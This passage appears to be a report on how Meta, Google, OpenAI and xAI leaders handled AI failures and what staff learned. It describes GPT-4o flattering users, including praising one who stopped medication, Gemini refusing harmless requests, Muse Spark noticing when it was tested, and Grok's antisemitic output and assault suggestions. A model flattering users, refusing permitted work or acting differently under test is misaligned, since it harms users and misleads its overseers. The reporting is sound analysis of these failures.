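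What the Llama 4 team would learn depends on why Zuckerberg was angry. If he was angry that nobody had told him about the special version, they would learn to give the boss bad news early, which is a good lesson. A just culture would treat people who honestly built a mediocre model differently from people who knowingly made it look better than it was. But LeCun said Zuckerberg lost confidence in everyone involved. If so, an engineer who had objected to the special version would have lost standing along with whoever chose it. She would have little reason to object next time, and a good reason to move to a team whose model was doing well.

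Zuckerberg had told employees that he wanted Llama 4 to rival the best models, and had promised the public a "beast". When a boss has already announced strong results, a team with weak ones is under pressure to find a flattering test. None of the reports describes him asking whether his promises had contributed to the problem.

The two failures are hard to compare. Galactica was an eight-person research project with warnings on the page, whereas Llama 4 was central to Meta's plans and its makers had presented it misleadingly, so leaders could reasonably be angrier about Llama 4. There is also no account from the Llama 4 engineers as good as Taylor's account of Galactica, only the unverified post and reports from unnamed insiders. The Decoder, drawing on the *Wall Street Journal*, says some developers feared Behemoth wouldn't live up to Meta's public claims, so at least a few people were still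 willing to voice doubts, though perhaps only to a reporter.

Meta was more candid about its next major model, Muse Spark, in April 2026. *Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Meta published a score of 89.5% on a test of advanced scientific reasoning, where models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic scored between 92.7% and 94.3%. Meta also said the model was weak at programming and long tasks. It disclosed that Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, had found that Muse Spark recognised it was being tested more often than any other model Apollo had seen. But Muse Spark came from Wang's new lab, which Meta had staffed partly by hiring from rivals at enormous salaries. Those researchers could admit they were behind their rivals at less risk to themselves than the Llama 4 team could have a year earlier.

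## What did Google's leaders do after Gemini's image failure?

In February 2024, people who asked Google's Gemini chatbot for historical pictures received images of black Founding Fathers, a female pope and a dark-skinned German soldier of the Nazi era. Gemini also often refused to draw white people, according to Michigan Public's *Google CEO Pichai says Gemini's AI image results "offended our users"*. Unlike Meta's leaders, who publicly defended Galactica and Llama 4, Google's leaders admitted within days that their product had gone wrong, and they promised to change how the company launched AI products.

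### How the images went wrong

Google senior vice-president Prabhakar Raghavan (2024) apologised on February 23, three weeks after Gemini began generating images of people. He gave two causes in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*. Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people but hadn't allowed for requests where a range was plainly wrong. The model had also become far more cautious than Google intended, and refused harmless requests as if they were sensitive.

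The tuning had a reasonable purpose, which was to vary how people looked when the user hadn't specified it. Image generators tend to reproduce imbalances in their training images, where most of the people may be white or most of the doctors male. Google has users all over the world, so variety makes sense when someone asks for a picture of a person walking a dog. It makes less sense for a medieval pope, because that request already limits what the person should look like.

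Raghavan didn't explain how the tuning worked. People close to the project gave Mike Solana a fuller account for his Pirate Wires article *Google's Culture of Fear*. They said Gemini sent each image request to a smaller language model, which rewrote it to add diversity. "Show me an auto mechanic" might become a request for an Asian mechanic, an African American woman holding a wrench, and so on. A separate image model then drew the picture from the rewritten request. If the smaller model rewrote a request for a German soldier of 1943 in the same way, the image model would draw the historically inaccurate soldiers that users saw.

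Solana is openly hostile to Google's diversity policies and his sources are anonymous, but this account fits both the pictures and the first cause Raghavan gave. It may also explain why the problem was hard to fix. If engineers had switched off the rewriting, they would probably have got the white male doctors back. To keep it, they needed a way to recognise every request where the historical context or the user's instructions already determined what people should look like.

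Raghavan promised "extensive testing" before the feature returned, and said he couldn't guarantee that Gemini would never produce embarrassing results again. This was honest, but he didn't explain why the tests before launch had missed a problem that a tester could have found by asking for a picture of the Founding Fathers.

### Pichai's memo

Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google and its parent company Alphabet, emailed staff on February 27. By then, Alphabet's shares had lost about $90 billion in value and the technology writer Ben Thompson had called for Pichai to resign, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2024), in *Sergey Brin, who ‘kind of came out of retirement’*.

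Pichai wrote that some of Gemini's answers, in words as well as pictures, were biased and had offended people. He called this "completely unacceptable" and admitted that "we got it wrong", according to the full text printed in The Star's *Google CEO blasts ‘unacceptable’ Gemini image generation failure*. He listed what Google would do:

- structural changes
- updated product guidelines
- improved launch processes
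- robust evaluations and red-teaming
- technical recommendations

Pichai did not blame anyone in particular, and the only thing he wrote about Google's teams was that they had been working around the clock on fixes. Fortune nevertheless described him in its headline as attacking his own employees (Hetzner, *Sundar Pichai blasts Google staff for offending customers with Gemini AI bias*, 2024). Someone who had built the feature may well have also read his words "completely unacceptable" as an attack on staff.

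Pichai's "we" was also vague. It could have meant the Gemini team, the executives who approved the launch or all of Google. He didn't mention any decision of his own or say what caused the failure. Raghavan had already told the public more about what went wrong than Pichai told his staff. Solana complained that Pichai couldn't even describe what had damaged users' trust, and on this point the complaint is fair.

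The promises in Pichai's email were sensible, but none came with a person responsible for it or an outcome that could be checked, both of which Google itself recommends for postmortems. A company-wide email isn't a postmortem, though, and Pichai did say that Google would review what had happened. Whether ordinary employees ever saw that review is unknown.

### Hassabis and Brin

The day before Pichai's email, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, took questions at a trade show in Barcelona. He said that Google had applied a "well-intended feature" too bluntly (Mobile Marketing Magazine's *Google DeepMind CEO pledges Gemini will be back ‘in a few weeks’*, 2024). He also called the problem "one of the nuances that comes with advanced AI" (Bloomberg's *DeepMind Chief Says Google’s Bungled AI Faces Feature Is Returning Soon*, 2024). The second remark minimised the failure a little, because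 it made a choice by Google's engineers sound like a property of the technology.

Sergey Brin, Google's cofounder, was blunter at a gathering in San Francisco a few days later. "We definitely messed up on the image generation," he said, and blamed this mostly on a lack of thorough testing. Of the four leaders, only Brin clearly named something the organisation had failed to do before the launch. He admitted that Google didn't yet know why its model leaned left in many cases, though he thought rival models would look just as odd if people tested them as deeply.

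Brin also said that Gemini was now at least 80% better on "the test cases that we've covered". If 50 of Google's test prompts had produced bad pictures before the repairs, an 80% improvement would leave 10. But the figure doesn't cover prompts that nobody had thought to test, which were the kind that had caused the failure.

### What changed afterwards

Hassabis had hoped to restore Gemini's ability to generate pictures of people within a couple of weeks. Google took six months, and restored it first for paying customers, in late August 2024. The delay suggests that the company took the promised testing seriously or that the problem was harder than Hassabis thought, and quite possibly both.

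Bloomberg's *Google Trims Jobs in Trust and Safety* (2024) reported that, three days after Pichai's email, Google was laying off fewer than ten people from a trust and safety team of about 250, while asking members of the same group to stand by over the weekend to test Gemini. None of those laid off worked directly on Gemini. Google said it had planned the cuts long before and that the reorganisation would eventually let it add trust and safety roles. Still, these employees were told their work was urgent in the same week that they lost colleagues. On Schein's theory, the cuts would have made more of an impression on them than the email.

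In April, Pichai announced a large reorganisation in *Building for our AI future*. He moved the responsible AI teams in Google's research division into Google DeepMind to put them closer to where the company builds its models. Other responsibility teams had recently joined the central trust and safety group. He also wrote that Google was standardising its launch requirements for AI features and spending more on red-teaming, partly so that answers would be "accurate and responsive to our users' prompts".

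These changes match several promises in the February email, and that last phrase describes what the image feature had failed to do. But Pichai never mentioned the images. He presented the reorganisation as a way to improve "velocity and execution", and as a continuation of a year of team mergers. The failure may have influenced the parts about testing, but most of the reorganisation, such as combining the Android and hardware groups, had nothing to do with Gemini's pictures.

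Pichai ended the note by telling employees that Google was a business and not a place to "fight over disruptive issues or debate politics". He was probably thinking of the sit-ins over Google's cloud contract with the Israeli government, since the company had just fired a number of staff over them. He also said it was important to preserve open discussion. But the instruction was awkward for anyone working on Gemini, because it's hard to discuss how a chatbot should depict race, or why it leans left, without debating politics.

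### AI Overviews

Google embarrassed itself again in May 2024, less than three months after Pichai promised better launches. The company had begun showing AI Overviews, summaries written by a language model, above ordinary search results for everyone in the United States. Users soon found one that recommended glue to keep cheese on pizza. Other summaries suggested putting gasoline in spaghetti and claimed that only 17 American presidents had been white, according to Platformer's *Google’s AI search setback*.

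Liz Reid, Google's head of search, published *AI Overviews*, a blog post explaining the errors, on May 30. Her best example was the advice to eat rocks. The system summarises the relevant pages it finds, but there were almost no serious pages about how many rocks to eat because hardly anyone had ever asked. It found a satirical article, republished by a geological software company, and summarised it as if it were sincere. The advice about glue came from a discussion forum. Reid wrote that Google had made more than a dozen technical improvements, including better detection of nonsensical questions and limits on satire and on advice from forums.

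This was a learning response about the software, since she named specific causes and fixes that addressed them. But she also minimised the failure in two ways. First, she stressed that many of the screenshots were fake. That was true of some alarming ones about smoking in pregnancy and leaving dogs in cars, but Platformer's reporter had confirmed the answer about rocks himself. Second, she wrote that Google had found a violation of its content policies in fewer than one in 7 million unique queries that produced an overview. That figure counts harmful or obscene content. A summary that is merely false, such as one about the number of white presidents, might not break those policies, so the figure doesn't measure how often AI Overviews were wrong.

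CNBC obtained audio of a company-wide meeting in June at which Reid told employees, "I don’t think we should take away from this that we shouldn’t take risks" (EMEA Tribune's reprint of CNBC's report, *Google search head says company has to take risks with AI*, 2024). She said Google shouldn't hold back features because of occasional problems, and that no amount of testing would find everything. She then thanked the teams that had worked on the corrections, gave staff a link for reporting bugs, and asked them to file every problem they saw, small or big.

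Edmondson would approve of the last part, but the first is harder to judge. Kevin Scott had similarly argued after Sydney that some faults only show up in public, and nobody at Google was likely to ask about eating rocks. But Google knew long before it built AI Overviews that the web is full of jokes and forum trolls. CNBC contrasts Reid's attitude with that of Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, who had said in December 2022 that Google had to move "more conservatively than a small startup" because it had more reputation to lose.

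### What employees said

The most direct claim about warnings comes from Solana, whose sources said the Gemini team knew before launch that the image feature was overdoing diversity. If so, Google's problem was more that nobody acted on the fault than that its tests missed it. Almost everyone he interviewed used the phrase "culture of fear", and he wrote that most were afraid to be noticed outside promotion season. But people who contact a hostile journalist are unlikely to be typical, and he conceded that a majority of Google's employees seemed happy.

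A former senior employee told Fox Business about pressure to launch. After ChatGPT appeared, this person said, reviewers judged Google's first chatbot, Bard, to be unsafe, but a manager edited their findings and passed Bard on for approval. The manager said that the usual review steps didn't apply because Bard was a preview. The former employee also said that product teams could refuse reviewers' requests to run tests, and that promotion depended on launching products. Google replied that these were old claims reflecting "a single former employee's view" and that they misrepresented how it launches products, according to *How a 'code red' meeting and ChatGPT led execs to take 'shortcuts'*.

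The story is about Bard in 2023, before Gemini's image failure, but it shows what the better launch processes Pichai promised would need to fix. Standard requirements help if product teams can no longer refuse the tests, but they would help less if managers were still promoted for launching products and gained nothing by waiting.

Other evidence suggests that staff did object, at least in 2023. According to doc.surf's *Google Gemini*, a copy of a Wikipedia article, they mocked the Bard announcement as "rushed" and "botched" on Memegen, Google's internal board for jokes, and later urged leaders not to release the chatbot, but Google released it anyway. Like the Microsoft employee who asked John Montgomery to reconsider, staff could have concluded that objecting was fairly safe but didn't work. Bloomberg reported in March 2024 that some of the people responsible for making Google's AI safe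 and accurate had felt disempowered for a year, as the company hurried to keep up with its rivals.

Several former employees blamed the company's culture for the images, but the ones who gave their names had left before the failure. David Kiferbaum, who worked at Google from 2015 to 2023, remembered weekly meetings at which the founders gave candid answers to hostile questions. In *How Google Blew Up Its Open Culture and Compromised Its Product* (2024), he argued that this openness had since disappeared. Another former employee said in *Google's Woke AI Wasn't a Mistake. We Know. We Were There* (Block and Reingold, 2024) that he had policed his own words at work. These memories may explain why someone on the Gemini team would have kept quiet before the launch, but they can't show what anyone learned from Pichai's reaction to the failure.

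Outside Google, much of the criticism fell on Jack Krawczyk, Gemini's product lead. Elon Musk called him a "nut" and said he was a big part of the problem. Krawczyk had made his X account private the day before, according to Hetzner. Yet none of Solana's sources could identify any one person as responsible, and Solana described thousands of people working on separate parts of the system. In his email, Pichai neither criticized nor defended Krawczyk. If Pichai had written that many people, including executives, had approved the feature, other product leads would have known what to expect if the same thing happened to them.

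### Better testing, or a list of errors to avoid?

Google's staff may have learned from all this to test more carefully. They may instead have learned which errors make their leaders angry.

Google's new launch requirements, its spending on red-teaming and the six months it took to bring back pictures of people are decent evidence that it improved its procedures. Outsiders can't easily check how well those procedures work. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025 without a model card, the document in which a developer describes a model's testing and limitations. A spokesperson said that Google had tested the model before release and that a report was coming, but a week later there was still none, according to Fortune's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro missing model card* (2025). Google may have done the testing well and just been slow to write it up.

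The leaders also reacted differently to different types of error. Pichai called biased pictures completely unacceptable. Three months later, when Google's most important product was showing people advice to eat rocks, Reid spoke of occasional problems and warned against becoming too cautious. The difference may have innocent explanations, since Pichai and Reid are different people, and a ridiculous answer about rocks probably offends fewer people than a picture that seems to erase their history. But an employee who heard both could reasonably have concluded that looking biased was worse than giving wrong answers.

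In February 2025, Brin added to this in a memo to employees who work on Gemini (Ma, *Sergey Brin told Google’s AI staff that working 60 hours a week*, 2025). He recommended working about 60 hours a week and said the race to build human-level AI was in its final stage. According to PYMNTS's *Google Co-Founder Pushes AI Team to Work 60-Hour Weeks* (2025), he also told them to stop "building nanny products", complained that Google's products were "overrun with filters and punts of various kinds" (punts here are refusals to answer), and wanted them to trust users more.

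Brin had a point, because Raghavan's post named needless refusals as one of two causes, and a chatbot that won't answer harmless questions is a bad product. But a filter that seems fussy to a founder may exist because a tester found something dangerous. After this memo, an engineer who wanted to add a filter had to worry about seeming overprotective as well as missing a launch date. The memo would do less harm if managers also told staff how to argue for filters they thought necessary.

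Little direct evidence from staff supports either reading. The only report of what the Gemini team itself concluded is Solana's, and it fits neither very well. Several people told him the team had decided its mistake was drawing black and Asian Nazis, which offended people of colour, rather than omitting white people from other pictures. Raghavan had described a broader fault that covered both. If Solana's sources were right, the team had drawn a narrower lesson than the one its leaders published, and might have fixed the images of Nazis but not those of popes and Vikings.

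Fear of speaking up probably varied widely across such a large company. 404 Media's *Google employees internally share memes about how its AI sucks* (2026) reported that in May 2026 employees were still mocking the company's AI products on Memegen, an internal board, one of them with a doctored slide announcing "entirely new ways to slop". Posting a joke there is much less risky than telling a vice-president to delay a launch. Two months later, employees who discussed low morale with reporters asked for anonymity because they feared retaliation, according to Axios' *Google's slump in AI race driven in part by low morale* (2026).

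## What did OpenAI's leaders do after the GPT-4o sycophancy update?

OpenAI withdrew a sycophantic update to GPT-4o in April 2025 and explained within a few days how the fault had got through. It admitted that some of its own testers had noticed something wrong before the launch. OpenAI employees later gave reporters a fuller and less flattering account. When Google's Prabhakar Raghavan apologised for Gemini's pictures, he did not explain how they had got past the company's tests.

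### From launch to rollback

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to seek people's approval rather than give them accurate or useful answers. OpenAI had already prohibited it in the Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) cites research in which convincing sycophantic answers were preferred to correct ones a fair share of the time. A company that trains a model on what people like therefore risks training it to flatter them.

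OpenAI began releasing the update on April 24 and finished the next day. Sam Altman, its chief executive, announced on X that the update had "improved both intelligence and personality". Users quickly found that ChatGPT now praised almost everything. Someone jokingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", and ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. Another user claimed to have stopped taking medication and to be hearing radio signals through the walls, and ChatGPT told them it was proud of them for speaking their truth.

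On Sunday, April 27, Altman wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made the model "too sycophant-y and annoying". He promised fixes and said OpenAI would at some point share what it had learned, adding that "it's been interesting", according to Fortune. That night, engineers changed the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday, they began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

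Altman admitted the fault within two days of the launch and didn't blame anyone for it. But he described the chatbot as "annoying", which understated the problem, since it had congratulated people on giving up their medication.

### Two explanations in four days

OpenAI published its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, on April 29. The company wrote that it had relied too much on short-term feedback and hadn't fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. The post didn't mention testers or the decision to launch. OpenAI promised more evaluations, but also wrote that no single default could suit 500 million weekly users and that people would soon be able to choose from several personalities.

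Offering a choice of personalities minimised the failure, because it treated flattery partly as a matter of taste. The choice helps someone who dislikes ChatGPT's gushing, but it does little for someone whose delusions ChatGPT has been endorsing, who may well choose the same personality again.

OpenAI published a second explanation, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, on May 2. Altman introduced it on X with the words "we missed the mark". In a piece with the same title, Willison (2025) recalled criticising the first explanation as "relatively thin", but he was delighted with the second and compared it to a good postmortem of an outage.

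### How training produced the flattery

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company updates a model. Engineers first train it to imitate good answers written by people or by other models. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model answers many prompts, OpenAI scores the answers, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The score combines several reward signals, such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The weight given to each signal largely determines how the model behaves.

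The April update added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

A hypothetical example shows how changes that are harmless individually can be harmful together. Suppose the main signal scores an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.5, while the thumbs signal scores them 0.5 and 0.9. If the main signal has 80% of the weight, the honest answer scores higher overall, 0.74 to 0.58. Now suppose two changes each cut the main signal's weight by 15 percentage points. With either change alone, the honest answer still scores higher, about 0.70 to 0.64, so an engineer who tested the changes one at a time would have approved both. With both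 changes, the main signal has half the weight, and the flattering answer scores higher, 0.70 to 0.65.

### How the update passed review

OpenAI did test the combined model, in four main ways:

- Offline evaluations gave it fixed sets of questions on subjects such as maths, coding and personality. The results were generally good, but no evaluation in the launch process measured sycophancy.
- Safety evaluations could block a launch, but they mostly looked for harm that a malicious user might do. Someone who sincerely asks whether to quit their medication isn't malicious.
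- An A/B test gave the new model to a small number of users and compared their reactions with other users' reactions to the old one. The users who tried it seemed to like it.
- In "vibe checks", experienced staff talked to the model to see whether anything seemed wrong. Some of them said that it "felt" slightly off.

The A/B test was poorly suited to detecting sycophancy. OpenAI judged the model by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, and it had just trained the model to earn more thumbs-up ratings. If ChatGPT had told a man in a manic state that he was a genius and he had clicked the thumbs-up, the conversation would have counted as a success.

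OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back an update that had scored well because of what it called "the subjective flags of the expert testers". It released the update, and later wrote that this was "the wrong call" and that the testers had noticed something its other tests had missed.

The newsletter Interconnects was sympathetic to OpenAI. It estimated that a company checks something like hundreds of signals before a release, and pointed out that odd models are common and relying on a feeling seems risky. These points are fair, but good scores in maths and coding don't show whether a model flatters users. The testers' unease was OpenAI's only evidence about flattery, so it deserved much more weight than one signal among hundreds would normally get.

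### What employees told reporters

*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a *New York Times* investigation published that November, draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Some spoke with the company's approval, and others spoke anonymously because they feared losing their jobs. The article reports that the warnings began in March, when Altman and other leaders received strange emails from people who said ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. Altman forwarded the emails to a few lieutenants and asked them to look into it.

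Staff called the April update HH. Four employees said it had stood out in the A/B test because users preferred its answers and were more likely to return daily. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, was overseeing the update, and the rate at which users returned had become an important measure for the company. The Model Behavior team was responsible for ChatGPT's tone and for the vibe check. A member of that team said HH was too eager to keep conversations going and praised users extravagantly. Three employees said the team set up a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy.

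This is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's account. The company had written that sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged" in hands-on testing and that some testers were more worried about tone and style. Perhaps nobody used the word in a formal test report. But if a team had a channel for discussing sycophancy before the launch, its objection was much more specific than a feeling that something was slightly off, which makes the decision to launch look worse.

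Some staff had also objected to the training method. *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off* (Low, 2025) reprints a *Wall Street Journal* report on how OpenAI trained GPT-4o. ChatGPT showed users pairs of answers millions of times a day, and engineers trained the model on users' choices. Early versions that relied heavily on this data hardly improved at science or reasoning, but did far better than expected on LM Arena, the leaderboard where Meta later entered its special version of Llama 4. People who worked on the model said engineers kept using these preferences in later updates, although some colleagues had warned that overusing them could make the model unsafe.

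OpenAI wrote in its second post that people had started using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it hadn't seen as much a year earlier. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research there, had seen something similar in 2020, when users of Replika, a companion app built on OpenAI's technology, became dependent on their chatbots. When she tested the underlying model with questions about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts, it sometimes gave disturbing, detailed guidance. She told the *Times* that some of the later harm had been foreseen.

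In autumn 2024, OpenAI's safety researchers and a team at MIT studied emotional reliance on ChatGPT by surveying more than 4,000 users and following 981 people for a month. Those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. This doesn't show that ChatGPT caused those outcomes, since lonely people may use it more. Still, it was a reason to be careful with an update whose main attraction was that people came back more often. OpenAI acknowledged that its research on emotional reliance hadn't yet become part of its launch process.

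### The version OpenAI went back to

On the Monday after the launch, staff met in a war room in San Francisco to work out what had gone wrong. They concluded that training had given too much weight to exchanges users liked, and that they urgently needed tests for sycophancy. Anthropic had developed such a test in 2022.

OpenAI told the public that users now had an earlier version "with more balanced behavior". That version, which staff called GG, dated from late March and was one of the two updates Altman had just described as too sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI didn't want to return to an older version because GG was better at maths, science and coding. The company adjusted GG's system prompt, but later acknowledged that such changes affect a model less than post-training does.

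The rollback removed HH, the version that had embarrassed OpenAI, but left hundreds of millions of people using GG, which was a milder sycophant. GG was "more balanced" only by comparison with HH. Employees who knew what GG was like could see that the company had first fixed the part of the problem the public had seen. OpenAI also declared an internal "code orange" over sycophancy that spring and assigned more people to work on it.

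### Which promises did OpenAI keep?

In its second post, OpenAI promised to:

- treat behaviour such as deception or a bad personality as grounds to block a launch, even if the only evidence was testers' judgment
- add tests for sycophancy to its launch process
- give more weight to hands-on testing in the final decision
- let volunteers try some updates early, in an "alpha" phase
- announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations

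The best evidence that OpenAI followed through concerns its testing. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (August 2025) gives GPT-4o a sycophancy score of 0.145, GPT-5's standard version 0.052, and its slower reasoning version 0.040, where lower is better. In early tests on live conversations, sycophantic answers were 69% less common with GPT-5 than with GPT-4o among free users, and 75% less common among paying users.

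OpenAI had also used a sycophancy score as a reward signal when training GPT-5. If the company scored the final tests in a similar way, GPT-5 might have partly learned to score well rather than to be less sycophantic. But psychiatrists at Stanford, working with the advocacy group Common Sense Media, judged GPT-5 better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems, though it still missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation.

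OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) then added emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to the standard tests required for future models. OpenAI published these results on October 27, along with its *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025), over three weeks after releasing the update they covered on October 3. They gave users much more information than OpenAI had provided about the April update.

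The promise to block launches is harder to check, because test scores don't show what happens when the scores are good but a tester is still unhappy. In *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs about AI, argued that testers should have a collective veto, so that anyone who wants to launch a model they dislike has to persuade them first. He conceded that OpenAI's promise went some way towards this, but he also complained that the company hadn't promised to stop training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI later said it had adjusted its training so that user feedback wouldn't have too much influence.

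In August, OpenAI also reorganised the team that had objected. According to Ammon News' *OpenAI reorganizes research team behind ChatGPT’s personality*, chief research officer Mark Chen told staff that the roughly 14 researchers in Model Behavior would join the larger Post Training group. Joanne Jang, who had founded the team, moved to a new project. There is no sign that these changes were a punishment, and working alongside the people who train the models could help the researchers catch faults earlier. But they would report to the head of the group whose work they had to criticise.

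### Growth targets return

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT without warning. Many users were furious. They found GPT-5 cold, and some felt they had lost a friend. One told Altman on Reddit to take the strength of their bond with GPT-4o as "a measure of success". OpenAI quickly restored the model for paying subscribers.

In October, Turley declared another "code orange", this time over competition. Four employees with access to OpenAI's Slack said he wrote that the company faced "the greatest competitive pressure we’ve ever seen" and that the new, safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users. He linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. The same month, Altman said on X that OpenAI had mitigated the serious mental health issues. By late November, users could choose a personality for ChatGPT, such as "quirky"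 or "friendly".

In early December, Altman declared a "code red" after Google's Gemini 3 overtook OpenAI's models on LM Arena. In a memo quoted in the *Journal* report that Low reprinted, he told staff to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals" and said OpenAI should top rankings like LM Arena. Seven months earlier, the company had blamed GPT-4o's sycophancy partly on giving such signals too much influence.

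Despite the memo, Altman may not have forgotten the episode. User feedback can be useful when it is balanced against other signals, and by then OpenAI had tests that it had lacked in April. A spokeswoman said the company balances feedback with expert review and extensive testing. But LM Arena is a poor target for a company worried about flattery, since people there vote for whichever answer they prefer, much as users did in the A/B test that HH won. Staff had also seen daily user numbers on internal dashboards and heard leaders celebrate them at company meetings. If Schein was right that staff learn from what leaders measure, they would have learned more about OpenAI's priorities from the dashboards and the 5% goal than from the May post.

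### Why OpenAI finally retired GPT-4o

In late October 2025, Altman described GPT-4o as a model that some users loved and that was harming others. He promised that paying adults could keep it, at least for now. Three months later, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would retire the model from ChatGPT on February 13. It explained that newer models offered similar warmth and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* adds that business customers could keep using it in custom versions of ChatGPT until April 3, and that outside developers could still build on it.

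OpenAI's announcement that it was withdrawing GPT-4o didn't mention harm. But To Vima's *Inside OpenAI's Decision to Kill the AI Model* reports that officials said in internal meetings they were withdrawing it partly because they found it difficult to contain its potential for harm. By then, OpenAI faced 13 lawsuits over suicides, breakdowns and other harm involving ChatGPT users, which gave it a strong reason not to say so in writing.

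OpenAI was also partly responsible for the low usage, because it limited GPT-4o to people paying at least $20 a month and made them pick it from a submenu for every new chat. Even so, 0.1% could amount to hundreds of thousands of people. Employees who attended the meetings would have noticed that the company gave the public the more comfortable of its two reasons.

### Was the second post a blameless postmortem?

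Four days after it began rolling back the GPT-4o update, OpenAI published a post with a timeline, several contributing causes and an explanation of why each test had missed the problem. OpenAI blamed no employee. The failure was especially hard to deal with because no single line of code was at fault and people had disagreed in advance about whether anything was wrong. OpenAI acknowledged that some staff had doubts and explained why it went ahead anyway, which neither Microsoft nor Google had done.

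Two former employees credited OpenAI for being open about the failure. Steven Adler, who had worked on safety there, was glad the company had said plainly that it ran no launch tests for sycophancy. Ryan Lowe, a recent critic of OpenAI, was also pleased that it had shared more, though he thought training on thumbs-up data at all was risky.

The post falls short of Google's standards for action items because none of its promises had an owner or a deadline. More importantly, it doesn't identify who approved the update. OpenAI wrote that "we decided to launch", and Georgetown Law was still asking in July who had made that decision. The company also didn't mention that HH had brought people back more often, or that staff had warned against relying on user preferences. It attributed the launch to "positive signals from the users who tried out the model", which sounds like deference to customers.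 Explaining why those signals had outweighed the testers' views would have required discussing growth targets, and the reviewers would have been writing about their own bosses' priorities.

### What could the overruled testers conclude?

OpenAI's testers had reason to be encouraged by the May 2 post. The company said publicly that they had been right, that it should have listened, and that their judgment could stop future launches. Few employees in the earlier episodes got anything like this. The Microsoft employee who asked John Montgomery to reconsider, for instance, was politely refused, and Microsoft later eliminated the team.

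Safety work may also have become more respected inside the company. In June, Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, gave staff a presentation on protecting vulnerable users. He told the *Times* that employees afterwards approached him at lunch or messaged him on Slack to say how much the work mattered. He said some described what relatives or friends had been through and offered to help. Heidecke had an interest in reporting this, since the praise was for his own team.

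Before the release of GPT-5.2 in December, OpenAI executives overruled some employees who wanted to delay the model to improve it. That dispute may not have been about safety, and a company can't wait until nobody objects to a release. But the same tester might still have wondered whether the objectors had got a proper hearing this time.

A tester might also have learned, more practically, to turn her next worry into a test before the launch meeting. The objection to HH was overruled because it was a judgment weighed against numbers, and OpenAI's most visible remedy was to turn that judgment into a number. A test would make her harder to overrule, but it would help little with a fault she noticed the day before a release or couldn't yet describe.

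## What did xAI's leaders do after Grok's failures?

Elon Musk's xAI blamed employees for two of Grok's failures in 2025, whereas OpenAI blamed no employee for GPT-4o's flattery. xAI blamed old code for a third failure. When people began using Grok that December to edit photographs of strangers so that they appeared undressed, xAI's leaders mostly blamed the users.

### Two unapproved changes

The first employee, who had recently joined from OpenAI, made an unapproved change to Grok's prompt in February 2025 that shielded Musk and Donald Trump from criticism. Nolan reports that cofounder Igor Babuschkin blamed this employee and said that "Elon was not involved at any point". The only remedy Babuschkin described was reversing the change. He was satisfied that users had been able to find the change, but relying on users means that unapproved edits are caught only after they go live.

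In mid-May, Grok began mentioning "white genocide" in South Africa in answers about baseball, animals and taxes. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) describes a user who asked whether a pitcher's reported pay was right and got an answer about attacks on farmers. Grok also wrote that it was "skeptical" that the Nazis had murdered about 6 million Jews.

On May 15, xAI announced that someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to the system prompt that told Grok to give a particular answer on a political topic. An employee had bypassed xAI's code review to make the change, according to *Grok's Fixation on South Africa*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. xAI attributed Grok's answer about the Holocaust to the same change. It didn't name the employee or reveal what they had written.

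In May, xAI also promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, to prevent employees from changing the prompts without review, and to monitor Grok constantly. These measures addressed a weakness, since a single employee had twice been able to change Grok's political answers. The May response was therefore partly a learning response, though the measures would have been more useful in February.

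### Sixteen hours in July

On July 4, Musk announced that xAI had improved Grok "significantly". Over the holiday weekend, the company added instructions to Grok's public prompt to assume that media viewpoints are biased and to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". On July 8, Grok praised Hitler, called itself "MechaHitler" and gave detailed suggestions for breaking into an X user's house and sexually assaulting him, according to Jewish Insider. The U.S. Senate's *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025) says Grok repeated one neo-Nazi trope more than 100 times in an hour.

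Musk joked that there was "never a dull moment on this platform", according to Fox Business' *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, goes on antisemitic tirade*. The next day he wrote that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts" and "too eager to please and be manipulated", and that xAI was dealing with it.

xAI apologised late on Friday, July 11, for "the horrific behavior that many experienced". Its explanation, quoted at length in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), begins at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7. An update to code upstream of the Grok account on X accidentally brought back some "deprecated" instructions, meaning ones that xAI had retired. The update ran for 16 hours before the company disabled the bot.

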